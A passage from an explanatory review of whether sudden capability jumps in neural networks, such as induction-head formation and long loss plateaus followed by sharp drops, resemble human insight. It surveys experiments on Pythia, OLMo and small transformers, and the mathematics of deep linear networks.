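A score on a whole test is still an average over questions, so it could hide sudden changes on single questions. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for such changes one example at a time in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. In one example, the model sees a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, which it has to supply. The probability it gave to the right number stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Because probability is a continuous measure, a cutoff in the scoring could not have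 produced this jump.

The timing of the jump varied widely between seeds. Some of the smallest models never learned to complete the string, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The chance variation that Zhao and colleagues found at the end of training therefore also affects when the jump happens. Other tasks, such as continuing a numbered list or working out which of two people in a sentence received something, gave similar results.

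Within a single run, different examples of the same task jumped at different times. The average over many examples can therefore rise smoothly, as can the average over learners who jump at different times. This explains how Xia and colleagues could find smooth curves and Baherwani and colleagues abrupt ones.

So at least some networks do acquire simple abilities suddenly. The evidence is limited to elementary tasks and models with fewer than a billion weights. For most of the training, checkpoints were 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so "sudden" means within that interval.

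Most training records are coarser than this. Du and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 43 billion tokens, while the copying jump that Olsson and colleagues found takes about 2.5 billion. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a language model for mathematics and search, gives scores for 54 checkpoints, on average about 78 billion tokens apart. Three of its tests have only 50 questions, and according to the report, only the overall trend on these is informative. Widely spaced checkpoints cannot make a single leap look like a climb over many checkpoints, so the smooth curves are evidence against a single leap. But a steep line between two neighbouring checkpoints could reflect either a leap or a gradual climb.

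Networks with equal loss can also differ in ability. In the grammar experiment, both rules fit the training questions perfectly, so two networks could do equally well on those questions and get opposite scores on the test. A large network may pass through the same levels of loss as a small one but use different methods at each level.

### Enlarging a network during training

Another objection is that a model's size can change. Engineers sometimes train a small network and then enlarge it, because this can take less computation than training a large one from scratch. A single network could therefore grow through a range of sizes and perhaps gain an ability along the way.

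*Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training* (2023) describes methods that enlarge a network without changing its outputs. One of them, Net2Net, splits existing weights to make new units. Suppose a unit produces the value *h* and passes it on with a weight of 0.6, so it contributes 0.6*h*. If an engineer adds an exact copy of the unit and gives each a weight of 0.3, together they contribute 0.3*h* + 0.3*h* = 0.6*h*, so the larger network produces the same output as before for every input.

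If a model is enlarged in a way that leaves its answers unchanged, it can't gain an ability at that moment, so any new ability has to come from further training. *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models* (2022) reports an enlargement of this kind. The loss was the same just before and just after the change, and with further training it followed the curve of a model that had been large from the start.

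Other methods change the outputs and tend to make the model worse at first. In *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025), which enlarges models made up of many specialised sub-networks, accuracy drops immediately after enlargement, and adding layers usually causes a larger drop than adding width. Models can still perform well later if enlargement changes their outputs. The most effective method in *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) does not preserve outputs, and adding some random noise to the enlarged network slightly improved its performance.

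Enlarging a network during training can test whether size causes a sudden change in one learner. Using Zhao and colleagues' counting task, an experimenter could train a one-layer network until it stopped improving, then add a layer without altering its outputs and continue training it alongside a copy that keeps its single layer. If only the enlarged network learned to count past the lengths it had practised, the lack of a second layer had been preventing it from learning to do so. Frequent checkpoints would show whether it learned suddenly after the layer was added. The usual scaling curve doesn't include this comparison.

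### Conditions for learning

A jump in ability between model sizes can reveal the conditions under which learning succeeds. For example, a network may need a certain number of layers, or larger networks may succeed more often with the same data. These are facts about what networks of a given kind can learn, much as the age at which most children understand conservation is a fact about children in general. They may help explain why a particular network learned something, but we can't tell from them when it did.

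Size is also a poor match for the obstacle in human insight. Someone stuck on VI = VI + VI has the same brain before and after finding the answer, and was held back by an assumption about the plus sign. But no change of approach would help a one-layer network that cannot count further. The six-layer network that follows the first-verb rule is a closer match, because other networks with the same design and training data learned the right rule.

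## What changes inside a language model when induction heads form?

The copying jump is a good place to look for restructuring because researchers know which parts of the network do the copying and can track them across checkpoints.

### How the circuit works

Suppose a text contains the tokens A, B and C, and then A again. If the pattern repeats, the next token is B. Two attention heads in different layers can produce this prediction together. The earlier one, a previous-token head, adds information to each position about the token just before it.

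| Position | Token | Note added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | "preceded by A" |
| 3 | C | "preceded by B" |
| 4 | A | "preceded by C" |

The induction head, in a later layer, attends from the A at position 4 to an earlier position whose note matches A. That is position 2, and the head copies the token there, which raises the probability of B. Without the note, nothing at position 2 would connect it with A. The notes must be in place before the induction head can use them, so the circuit needs two layers and cannot form in an ordinary one-layer model.

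The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore test for induction heads using a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and makes the model more likely to predict that token. Memorised word pairs don't help predict random tokens, so a model that passes this test is using a different method.

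### From coincidence to cause

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared as in-context learning improved sharply, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. More than three-quarters of the final improvement came in that window. The loss curve also has a bump there, the only stretch of training in which the loss starts to fall faster instead of more slowly. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

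Olsson and colleagues also recorded each checkpoint's loss on 10,000 tokens from different texts and plotted the two main directions in which these losses varied. Each multilayer model's path on this plot turned abruptly while its induction heads were forming. No planned change in the training settings coincided with the turn, and small models trained on different text changed in the same way.

However, coincidence in timing is weak evidence when many things change at once. Barez and colleagues cite work by Aoyama and Wilcox in which heads that follow grammatical relations specialised in the same period of training as induction heads. To find out what the induction heads contribute, researchers have to interfere with them.

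Olsson and colleagues removed individual attention heads from trained models more than 50,000 times. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. This was true from the start of the jump to the end of training. Removing the heads also greatly reduced in-context learning in small models with MLPs, the components of a standard transformer that process each token separately. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their full-scale models.

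Removal shows what a finished circuit does. To interfere with its formation, they changed the network's design. An attention head finds relevant tokens by comparing a *query*, computed from the current token, with a *key*, computed from each token it might attend to. In the "smeared key" design, the key at position *j* also includes some of the preceding token's key:

new key = *s* · *k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) · *k*ⱼ₋₁,

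where *k*ⱼ is the ordinary key and training sets *s* between 0 and 1 for each head. When *s* is close to 0, the key at B is almost entirely the key of A. A head that searches for A then lands on B without any help from an earlier layer.

With smeared keys, one-layer models developed the in-context learning they otherwise lack, and deeper models made the jump earlier. This counts against the possibility that the jump comes from models learning to combine their layers, since a one-layer model has no layers to combine. But smeared keys give every head some information about preceding tokens, which may be useful for more than copying. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large improvement, and that other mechanisms may add to it in large models.

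The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the kind of model. The ratings below are their own.

| Evidence | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys move the jump | Medium, from an intervention | Medium, from an intervention | Weak, from an intervention |
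| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong that the heads contribute, medium that they account for most of it | Not tested |

The evidence is also better for the jump itself than for the rest of training. Other mechanisms may contribute after the jump, even though the in-context learning score stays at about 0.4 nats. The score is measured from the loss at the 50th token, which keeps falling, and gaining another 0.4 nats from a lower starting point is probably harder. Barez and colleagues describe one candidate from work by Yin and Steinhardt, in which some induction heads later turn into heads that represent the task illustrated by the examples in a prompt and come to dominate learning from such examples.

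### A sudden change without a decisive example

Researchers can also interfere with the circuit's formation by changing the training text. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training text from which small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million weights, learn to copy. They estimated how far each training sample in a window around the jump moved an induction head's weights in a direction that improved the head's copying. They then repeated the training after removing or duplicating the most influential samples, which made up at most 10 per cent of the total.

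Removing these samples delayed or suppressed the induction heads, while duplicating them made the heads form sooner. In-context learning shifted in the same direction. Removing or duplicating the same number of random samples had little effect.

The most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, mathematical markup and meaningless strings like "AczgAczgAczg". To check that these samples were influential because of their structure, Chen and colleagues had a language model extract the patterns and write programs that generate new text with them. Adding the artificial text raised induction scores by 10 to 16 per cent at the end of the training interval.

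Chen and colleagues call the parallel shift in in-context learning direct causal evidence that induction heads support it, though they acknowledge that there could be a hidden common cause. Any method of using earlier text helps a model predict repetitive text, so removing repetitive text from training could slow in-context learning in several ways, only one of which involves induction heads. Smearing the keys targets the circuit more specifically, but it changes the network's design, which removing repetitive text does not. The two experiments together therefore make a stronger causal case than either one alone.

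More surprisingly, Chen and colleagues found the influential samples spread evenly across the window rather than clustered just before the jump. When they replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from as early as step 1,000 or as late as step 2,000, the replacements still worked better than random samples. The induction heads continued to develop even when the training program skipped 95 per cent of the samples in the window.

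Chen and colleagues infer that training steadily pushes the network towards the circuit, and that the jump comes after enough training. The influential text affects when the jump happens more than whether it does, since the altered runs eventually reached similar induction scores. The finding that this text is evenly spread applies only to the window they analysed, because estimating the influence of all the training text was impractical.

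No single example therefore seems to have triggered the jump. In the matchstick experiment, by contrast, one sentence about changing the operators helped some people find a solution. But people can also have insights without a hint, so the lack of a trigger does not count much against the comparison.

### Three numbers out of 19

The steady push leaves open whether the induction circuit can produce a sudden change by itself or needs other learning to happen first. It can do so by itself in a much simpler network. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, gave a two-layer network a list of items, each followed by a label, then repeated one of the items and had the network supply its label.

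The network has 28*D*² weights, where *D* is the number of values used to represent an item, so it has 114,688 weights if *D* is 64. Muşat and colleagues proved that training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways, each described by one number. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every training step uses the average over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred direction.

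Only three of the 19 numbers became large in ordinary training, and the loss dropped as they grew. These three correspond to the steps of the induction circuit. The first makes each label attend to the item before it, the second makes the final item attend to the label whose stored item matches it, and the third makes the model output that label.

Muşat and colleagues then trained the network with only these three numbers free to change. The loss followed nearly the same course and dropped slightly sooner. In this task, then, forming the induction circuit is enough to produce the plateau and the drop, though a full language model learns a great deal else at the same time. Muşat and colleagues also proved that the three numbers always emerge in a fixed order, and that the time this takes grows with the square of the length of the list, so doubling the list roughly quadruples the time.

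### Rival circuits

A model can often predict the next word in ordinary text without looking back for a repeated pattern. For example, "Turing" is a good guess after "Alan" in a text about computer science. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied how memorised associations like this affect the induction circuit.

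In their small networks, the memorised associations formed first. Training changes weights only where there is error to reduce, so once the associations predicted most answers correctly, little error was left to drive the induction circuit. Suppose a share *r* of the words to be looked up are too rare to memorise, and a share *v* of the common ones have an unusual continuation, such as "Alan Baker". The push towards the induction circuit then shrinks to approximately

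*r* + (1 − *r*)*v*

of its original strength. If both shares are 10 per cent, the circuit receives 19 per cent of the push it would otherwise get. If half of the common words have unusual continuations, it receives 55 per cent.

Repetition has the opposite effect. In long contexts, if the relevant pair appears *b* times, the push is about *b* times as strong. This prediction fits Chen and colleagues' finding that repetitive text is especially influential.

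Past success can hold people back too, but someone stuck on a matchstick puzzle is using a method that fails, whereas a language model's memorised associations usually give the right answer. The gear problems are a closer match because students were already solving most of them before they discovered the odd-even rule.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) describes a similar competition in two-layer transformers. Each training sequence came from one of a fixed number of Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. At first, the networks predicted each state according to how often it had appeared in the sequence so far. Their next method of prediction depended on the number of chains.

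When trained on few chains, a network memorised them all and learned to recognise which one a sequence came from. Above a threshold number of chains, it abruptly formed an induction circuit instead. This circuit estimates what usually follows the current state from the sequence itself, so it also works on chains that were not in the training data. Gibson and colleagues attribute the threshold to which circuit forms first. Above the threshold, the time the induction circuit took to form did not depend on the number of chains.

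Even when the induction circuit formed first, the network later replaced it with the memorised solution for a range of chain numbers above the threshold. Its training loss continued to fall, but it could no longer handle new chains. The induction circuit lasted longer when the number of chains was closer to the top of this range, and halving the distance from the top made it last about four times as long. A sudden change in a network can therefore reverse while its performance on the training data keeps improving, whereas people who have solved one puzzle of a given type usually go on solving others.

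Random starting weights also affect which layers form the induction circuit. In a three-layer network, the circuit can use the first and second layers, the first and third, or the second and third. Musat and colleagues varied two of the starting weights and found sharp boundaries between some of the regions that led to different versions of the circuit.

### An ability that outlasts its parts

The parts can also change within a single network. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint from June, follows three larger models through training: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The first two have about a billion weights each. OLMoE has 7 billion but uses only about a billion for any one token. Xu tested each attention head at up to ten checkpoints per model, using 2,000 random sequences that contained a repeated token. A head counted as an induction head if its attention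 to the correct token was at least 50 times its average attention to other positions.

Xu compared the first induction heads in each model with the final ones. Of the heads that appeared in either set, only 33% appeared in both for Pythia and OLMo, and 29% for OLMoE.

The overlap can be 0.33 even if no early heads drop out, as when a circuit grows from one head to three and keeps the original. OLMo's circuit gained heads without losing any. In the other two models, strong induction heads lost the pattern. The two strongest early heads in OLMoE fell from 165 and 156 times the comparison level of attention to 3 and 1 times that level.

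Xu removed such heads to test whether they still mattered. In Pythia, removing three of them when the circuit first formed reduced accuracy on the copying test by 10.2 percentage points. Removing the same three at the end of training did not reduce accuracy. By then they had become *attention sinks*, heads that attend mostly to the first token, whatever that token is.

One of OLMoE's early induction heads instead began to attend to the previous occurrence of the current token, which Xu considers another step of the copying process. Removing it at the end of training still lowered the model's accuracy on this test by 3.1 points, from only about 4 or 5 per cent. Counting only heads with the usual induction pattern therefore misses some heads that contribute to copying. Xu had only one training run for each model, so which heads changed may be due to chance.

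This turnover continued long after the ability had appeared, which weakens the case for equating a jump in ability with a reorganisation of the model's circuits. A researcher who compared only an early checkpoint with the finished model would find large differences between their circuits, but many of those differences could have arisen after the jump.

The spread of attention sinks was another large internal change. In OLMo, at least three induction heads were present by 23 billion tokens, but sinks did not make up half of all heads until 264 billion. In OLMoE, the corresponding figures were 20 billion and 419 billion. Xu concludes that induction forms 10 to 20 times earlier than attention sinks, measured in tokens. However, this compares when a few induction heads appear with when half of all heads are sinks. At OLMoE's first checkpoint, induction heads were already present, and 3.5 per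 cent of all heads were already sinks. There is good evidence that most sinks form later than induction heads, but not that the first sinks do. Pythia's checkpoints were too far apart to show which began to form first.

### How far apart are the checkpoints?

Widely spaced checkpoints also make it hard to judge how sudden a change was. Xu calls the spread of sinks in OLMo a sharp phase transition, because their share rose from 7.4 to 70.3 per cent between neighbouring checkpoints, and calls the spread in OLMoE gradual. But OLMo's two checkpoints were 147 billion tokens apart, so the share rose by an average of 0.43 percentage points per billion tokens. In OLMoE, it rose slightly faster on average, from 3.5 to 42.2 per cent between 20 and 104 billion tokens, or 0.46 points per billion.

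By this measure, the "gradual" rise was slightly faster. OLMo's rise looks sharper partly because the token axis is logarithmic, which makes the step from 117 to 264 billion tokens look shorter than the step from 20 to 104 billion. Xu acknowledges that the true change in OLMo could be sharper or smoother than the checkpoints suggest.

The timing of induction is also uncertain. The head that was Pythia's strongest induction head at the end of training rose from 3.9 times the comparison level at 1.07 billion tokens to 172 times at 6.3 billion. The gap between these checkpoints is twice as long as the window that Olsson and colleagues identified, so a gradual rise and an abrupt one would look the same. In a separate calibration in Xu's paper, at least one Pythia head had already reached 125 times the comparison level at training step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens. Strong induction therefore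 seems to have appeared between about 1 and 2 billion tokens, much earlier than the 6 billion that Xu gives as the milestone. In OLMoE, induction heads were already present at the first published checkpoint, so the public checkpoints can't show how they formed.

Xu also reports a possible precursor, a rise in the variety of a head's outputs across the test sequences. In Pythia's strongest induction head, this measure rose from 2.6 to 27.4 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. At that point the head still attended less to the correct token than to the comparison positions. But the measure also rises in heads that become sinks or specialise in other ways, so it could at most indicate that a head is taking on some role, not which one. Xu found the precursor by choosing final induction heads and looking back through their history. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all such evidence is retrospective,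 and that researchers still need to show they can predict a change before it happens.

### The case against the five tests

Olsson and colleagues followed each network through its own training, so the copying jump they saw happened within a single learner. The jump also appears under different metrics. The in-context learning score is continuous, and calculating it from tokens other than the 50th and 500th did not change the conclusion. The bump in the loss and the improved predictions of individual tokens are further evidence that does not depend on an all-or-nothing score.

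Induction heads form after a delay, but the delay is hardly an impasse. The training text contained repetition from the start, yet the language models made little use of distant context for the first 2.5 billion tokens. Meanwhile, their overall loss was falling as they learned other things. The networks trained on Markov chains came closer to being stuck. Their loss levelled off near the value expected from simply counting states, then dropped steeply when the induction circuit formed. In the large language models, however, the induction jump came early in training, and they had no record of failed attempts at copying comparable to a solver's failed moves.

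The evidence that this reorganisation causes the jump is strong for small models, where removing heads, changing the design and changing the training text all have the expected effects. For large models, the evidence is mainly that their curves resemble those of small models. Olsson and colleagues think a shared mechanism is the simplest explanation for that resemblance, which is reasonable but weaker evidence than a direct test would provide.

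The internal change is the strongest part of the case for comparing these jumps to insight. In the Markov-chain networks, the first layer stopped averaging over nearly the whole sequence and began to focus on the preceding state at the same time as the network switched from using counts of single states to counts of pairs. This changed how the network represents the sequence and made a more general method possible. A study discussed later, which held parts of the circuit fixed during training, suggests that some parts develop gradually even though the whole changes abruptly.

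The resemblance to human restructuring is incomplete. A person solving a matchstick problem has to give up the assumption that the plus sign is fixed, but a language model that forms induction heads can keep what it has learned about common word pairs, because the new circuit can work alongside the old associations. The new circuit can even make a prediction worse when the two conflict, as with the first "Mrs Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

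## Why does gradual training produce a long plateau and then a sudden drop in error?

Training changes a network's weights in small steps, chosen by the same rule throughout. Even so, the error can stay almost level for most of a run and then drop, as it did in the networks that learned Markov chains. A network with only two weights can behave the same way, and it is simple enough to solve exactly.

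### Two weights that depend on each other

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Take a single feature of the data, such as a link between one input pattern and a group of outputs. If the first layer passes the feature on with weight *v* and the second with weight *w*, the network represents it with strength *a* = *vw*. Let *s* be the correct strength. Training reduces the squared error (*s* − *a*)² by changing the weights at the rates

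*T* d*v*/d*t* = *w*(*s* − *a*) and *T* d*w*/d*t* = *v*(*s* − *a*),

where *T* is a constant that sets the speed of training. Each weight changes in proportion to the other, because adjusting *v* barely affects the output if the second layer then multiplies the result by almost zero. If the two weights start out equal, the strength follows

*T* d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*).

Learning is slow at the end because little error remains. It is also slow at the start, when the error is largest, because *a* is tiny. From a starting strength *a*₀, the solution is

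*a*(*t*) = *s* / (1 + (*s*/*a*₀ − 1)e^(−2*st*/*T*)).

The table gives its values for *s* = 1 and two starting strengths.

| Time | Strength, starting at 0.001 | Squared error | Strength, starting at 0.000001 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.000001 | 1.00 |
| 2*T* | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.00005 | 1.00 |
| 4*T* | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.99 |
| 6*T* | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
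| 8*T* | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

Starting from a strength of 0.001, the feature reaches half strength after 3.5*T* and takes 2.2*T* to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. Starting from 0.000001, the wait for half strength doubles to 6.9*T*, but the rise still takes 2.2*T*. So a long wait before a quick improvement doesn't require a search or an impasse.

The learning process doesn't change when the rise begins either. The quantity ln(*a*/(*s* − *a*)) increases at the constant rate 2*s*/*T* throughout training. The squared error has no cutoff that could create a jump, but it barely changes as *a* grows while *a* is still tiny.

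The plateau comes from multiplying the two weights together. With a single layer, the strength would follow *T* d*a*/d*t* = *s* − *a*, so it would grow fastest at the start and reach half its final value after 0.69*T*.

When the data contain several features, the network learns the strongest first. Starting from 0.001, a feature with *s* = 0.5 reaches half strength after 6.2*T*, compared with 3.5*T* for *s* = 1. If the features differ enough in strength, the total error falls in steps. The exact solution assumes special starting weights that keep the features from interfering with one another, but Saxe and colleagues found that it roughly matched simulations that started from small random weights. It also matched a nonlinear network on the same task, though they expected this to depend on the task.

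*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) uses this kind of model to explain why concepts might develop in stages. The internal representations of different items separate progressively, through a series of rapid transitions, in a deep linear network but not in a shallow one. The paper compares this to how children's knowledge develops, not to how someone solves a puzzle.

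Extra layers can make the wait much longer. With three equal weights, each grows in proportion to the product of the other two. The wait is then roughly *T*/(*sε*), where *ε* is the starting size of each weight, so it is about 100*T* if *ε* is 0.01 and 1,000*T* if *ε* is 0.001. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) proves that a similar rule holds for many nonlinear networks. If only one layer starts small, the wait doesn't depend on how small its weights are. With two such layers, the wait grows with log(1/*ε*), and with *r* ≥ 3, it grows with 1/*ε*^(*r*−2), where *r* is the number of layers that start small. Layers that start at an ordinary size change the wait only by a constant factor.

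### Useful features behind a level error

The exact solution also assumes that the network's features already point in the right directions, so only their strength has to grow. A feature's direction is the mixture of inputs it responds to. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, instead started one layer with random directions and the other at zero. When the starting weights are very small, the directions line up with the data early, while the loss stays at its initial value. The loss falls only later, as the features grow stronger. The network therefore changes what it responds to before the error drops, and that change is the nearest thing here to restructuring.

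Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, found the same order of events in nonlinear networks. In one set of 50 runs, the correct output depended on only two input directions. A 0-to-1 measure of how well the network had recovered both directions rose from 0.028 to 0.986 in the first 200 updates, while the loss stayed near its starting value of 1. To test the features, Kumar fitted a new output layer to them without changing the network itself. The error with this new layer was 0.829 for the initial features and 0.455 for those from update 200. By then the features allowed much better predictions, but the network's own output was still too small to benefit from them. The simulations used exact averages over all possible inputs, so they leave out the noise of ordinary training.

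*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) reports that freezing a network's deeper layers partway through training stopped the loss from falling, while unfreezing them caused a flat loss to start falling. In both cases, the network's alignment with the relevant features kept improving. Letting only the second layer train was enough to remove the plateau, but letting only the layer next to the output train was not. A flat loss may therefore mean that later layers are not yet using what earlier ones have learned.

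### Three positions out of 50

In the linear network, improving a feature always reduces the error at least slightly. Other tasks seem to give a learner no useful feedback until it has the whole answer. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied one such task, sparse parity. Each example is a row of *n* numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the numbers in *k* fixed positions. The network has to discover which positions matter. If three of 50 positions matter, there are 19,600 possible sets. A learner that uses two of the right positions and one wrong one will be correct exactly half the time, the same as guessing.

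Many kinds of network solved small versions of this task. Their accuracy usually stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then rose quickly to 100. This looks like what would happen if training changed the weights at random until it found the right set.

But if training were a random search in which each guess had the same small chance of success, about one run in ten would finish within a tenth of the average time. In a million trials, Barak and colleagues saw no run finish far ahead of the median. The time also depended heavily on the starting weights, and runs with the same starting weights took similar times even when they trained on different random examples. Making the network wider eventually stopped reducing the training time, whereas it should keep helping if each additional unit were another independent guess.

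Training can begin to separate relevant inputs from irrelevant ones because the average push on their weights differs slightly. For example, a single unit might add up five inputs, each with a weight of 1, and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If two of the inputs matter, Barak and colleagues' formula gives an average push of 0.1875 on their weights and −0.0625 on the other three. The relevant weights therefore begin to grow and the others begin to shrink, although the unit cannot yet predict the answer.

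In larger problems the difference is smaller, and the randomness of a small batch of examples can hide it. Over many steps the randomness tends to cancel out while the difference adds up. Barak and colleagues proved that this leads to a solution for certain starting weights and very large batches. For ordinary random weights and small batches, their evidence is mainly experimental.

They also analysed an idealised network that multiplies *k* sums together. Each relevant weight grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other relevant weights, much as in a deep linear network. When *k* is at least three and there are many positions, the network spends nearly all its training time reducing its error from 50 to 49 per cent, after which the error falls comparatively quickly.

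In ordinary networks, the largest change in any weight since the start of training rose gradually during the plateau, but it behaved differently when noise replaced the correct answers. Researchers can calculate this measure without knowing which positions matter, so it could in principle help distinguish a network that is slowly learning from one that is not. The plateau depends on the network as well as the task. In some wide networks whose units raise their input to a power, the error fell steadily from the beginning.

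### Learning where to attend

Transformers can also make hidden progress, and experimenters can interfere with it. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on moving sums. The network receives 16 numbers between 1 and 16 and has to produce 16 outputs. The first output copies the first number, and each later output is the sum of two neighbouring numbers, minus 17 if the sum is 17 or more. For example, 3, 5, 16 becomes 3, 8, 4. Every training step used 256 new examples, so the network could not succeed by memorising old ones.

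The loss levelled off early and then dropped suddenly. During the plateau, the network got the first output right but most of the others wrong. Networks trained on other tasks also found partial solutions. A network trained to add two numbers of up to four digits first learned to predict whether the total had an extra leading 1. Another, trained to rearrange a list in a specified order, learned to produce the right numbers in the wrong order.

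The network also repeated itself. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80 per cent of its outputs were the same as the next one, compared with about 6 per cent in the correct answers. Its internal states for different positions became nearly parallel as well. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction, rose to about 0.95. This similarity appeared after the attention layer and was absent before training.

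Repetition in the training data doesn't seem to be the cause. On a task whose correct answers never contained the same number twice in a row, the network still used only a few different numbers in its answers. When Gopalani and Hu made the correct answer a single number repeated 16 times, the loss fell without a noticeable plateau. They suggest that repetitive outputs are easier to learn, but leave open why the internal states become so similar.

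While the loss barely changed, attention was improving. To produce the output 8 in the example, the network needs to attend to the 3 and the 5. Gopalani and Hu measured progress as

Σ |*A*ᵢⱼ| over the pairs of positions the task requires / Σ |*A*ᵢⱼ| over all pairs,

where *A*ᵢⱼ is the attention from output position *i* to position *j*. This share rose from near 0 to about 0.8 over training, and the rise began well before the loss dropped. Between steps 50 and 150, repetition and the similarity of the internal states also declined, even though the loss hardly moved.

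To test whether attention was causing the delay, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention to the correct positions by a constant during training. Multiplying it by 10 from the start shortened the plateau and kept the similarity of the internal states below about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened the plateau and the period of repetition. They also gave a new network the embeddings (the numbers that represent each token and its position) and attention weights from a finished run, then trained the remaining parts from scratch. This network learned much faster, with no significant plateau. The plateau remained when they gave it the finished embeddings without the attention weights, or the finished layers that process each token separately.

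This is good evidence that learning where to attend was the bottleneck in this task. It doesn't explain why attention takes so long to learn, which Gopalani and Hu also leave open. Other researchers had attributed the plateau to softmax, the operation that normally turns attention scores into shares that add up to 1. But the plateau appeared in Gopalani and Hu's main network, which didn't use softmax. Adding softmax made the plateau longer.

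Baherwani and colleagues tried the same kind of intervention on two other tasks. In one, each of 16 outputs was a parity of three out of 16 inputs. Biasing attention towards the right inputs let the network learn smoothly and almost at once. In the other, a network had to predict rows of coloured cells, where each cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With 512 cells in a row, ordinary training made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the bias, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, however long the rows were.

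Baherwani and colleagues also took attention patterns from Pythia language models that had just acquired a simple ability, such as completing a repeated string, and inserted them into the preceding checkpoint. Replacing the patterns of 16 selected heads recovered most of the later model's improvement on the example being tested, so the rest of the earlier model could already use the information once attention supplied it. But they chose the heads that helped most on that same example, so the result doesn't show how well those heads would work on other examples.

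In these experiments attention often changed abruptly, whereas Gopalani and Hu saw it improve gradually before the loss fell. Averaging may explain part of the difference, since the progress measure combines many positions that could have changed at different times. But averaging alone would not make attention improve before the loss does. Attention may improve before the loss drops in some tasks and change at the same time in others.

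### Traces in language models

Gopalani and Hu looked for the same symptoms in full language models by having early checkpoints answer 100 science questions. In four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the similarity between internal states started at 0.4 to 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. Many of the answers were just one token repeated, such as a line break. In a version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights, similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest available checkpoint, and fell to 0.43 by step 600.

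These results show that large models go through a similar repetitive stage, but they don't establish that slow learning of attention causes the stage or that the stage delays a particular ability. Gopalani and Hu changed attention during training only in the small networks. The stage also ends very early, so it cannot explain a plateau that lasts for much of a language model's training.

*Grokking* is a related delay in which a network fits its training data but only much later begins to do well on new examples. Barak and colleagues observed it when they trained parity networks repeatedly on a limited set of examples. The plateaus in Gopalani and Hu's experiments are different because the network always sees new examples and the training loss remains high.

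### Is a network on a plateau stuck?

A network on a plateau can look like a person at an impasse. The moving-sum network gets the easy part right and then keeps giving much the same answer, as a matchstick solver might keep moving the numerals. But the solver persists because of past experience, while the network begins repeating itself soon after a random start, before it has learned any method for the sums.

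In the phase-transition account of insight, someone at an impasse is in a stable state, like a ball in a hollow. The linear network instead starts near an unstable point, where even a tiny strength grows. It learns slowly there because the error surface is almost flat. Saxe and colleagues point out that such networks have no stable states except the best available solutions. Gibson and colleagues calculated a similar error surface for their Markov-chain networks, flat at the start and then dropping sharply. No stable state is weakening on this kind of plateau, so there is no reason to expect the warning signs that researchers look for before human insights.

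A brief disturbance could distinguish a flat plateau from a hollow. If an experimenter doubled *a* in the linear network while *a* was still tiny, with *s* = 1, the network would stay about 0.35*T* ahead of schedule, and the rise would come that much sooner. In a hollow, the effect of a small push would fade. The parity experiments fit a flat plateau, since differences in the starting weights still affected when a network succeeded, even after a long plateau. Gopalani and Hu's experiments can't settle the question for attention because the bias stayed in place once it was introduced. Removing it after a few steps would be a better test.

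The network keeps learning during these plateaus, but the delay in performance is real, since even a continuous loss stays nearly level while the network trains on relevant examples. The jump could still resemble insight, because people solving matchstick puzzles may also attend more and more to the plus sign before they find the answer. But the linear and parity networks have no mistaken assumption to give up, and their earlier learning doesn't get in the way, unlike the memorised word pairs that interfere when induction heads form.

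## Can an ability appear suddenly because several skills were learned slowly?

Many tasks need several skills at once. To multiply 47 by 86 on paper, a child has to know the times tables, carry digits and line up the columns. A child who has learned everything except carrying will still get most such problems wrong, and may start getting them right soon after learning to carry. The conjunction account explains some sudden jumps in machine ability in the same way. A model fails at a task until it has learned the last skill the task needs, so slow progress on the separate skills could lead to a sudden new ability.

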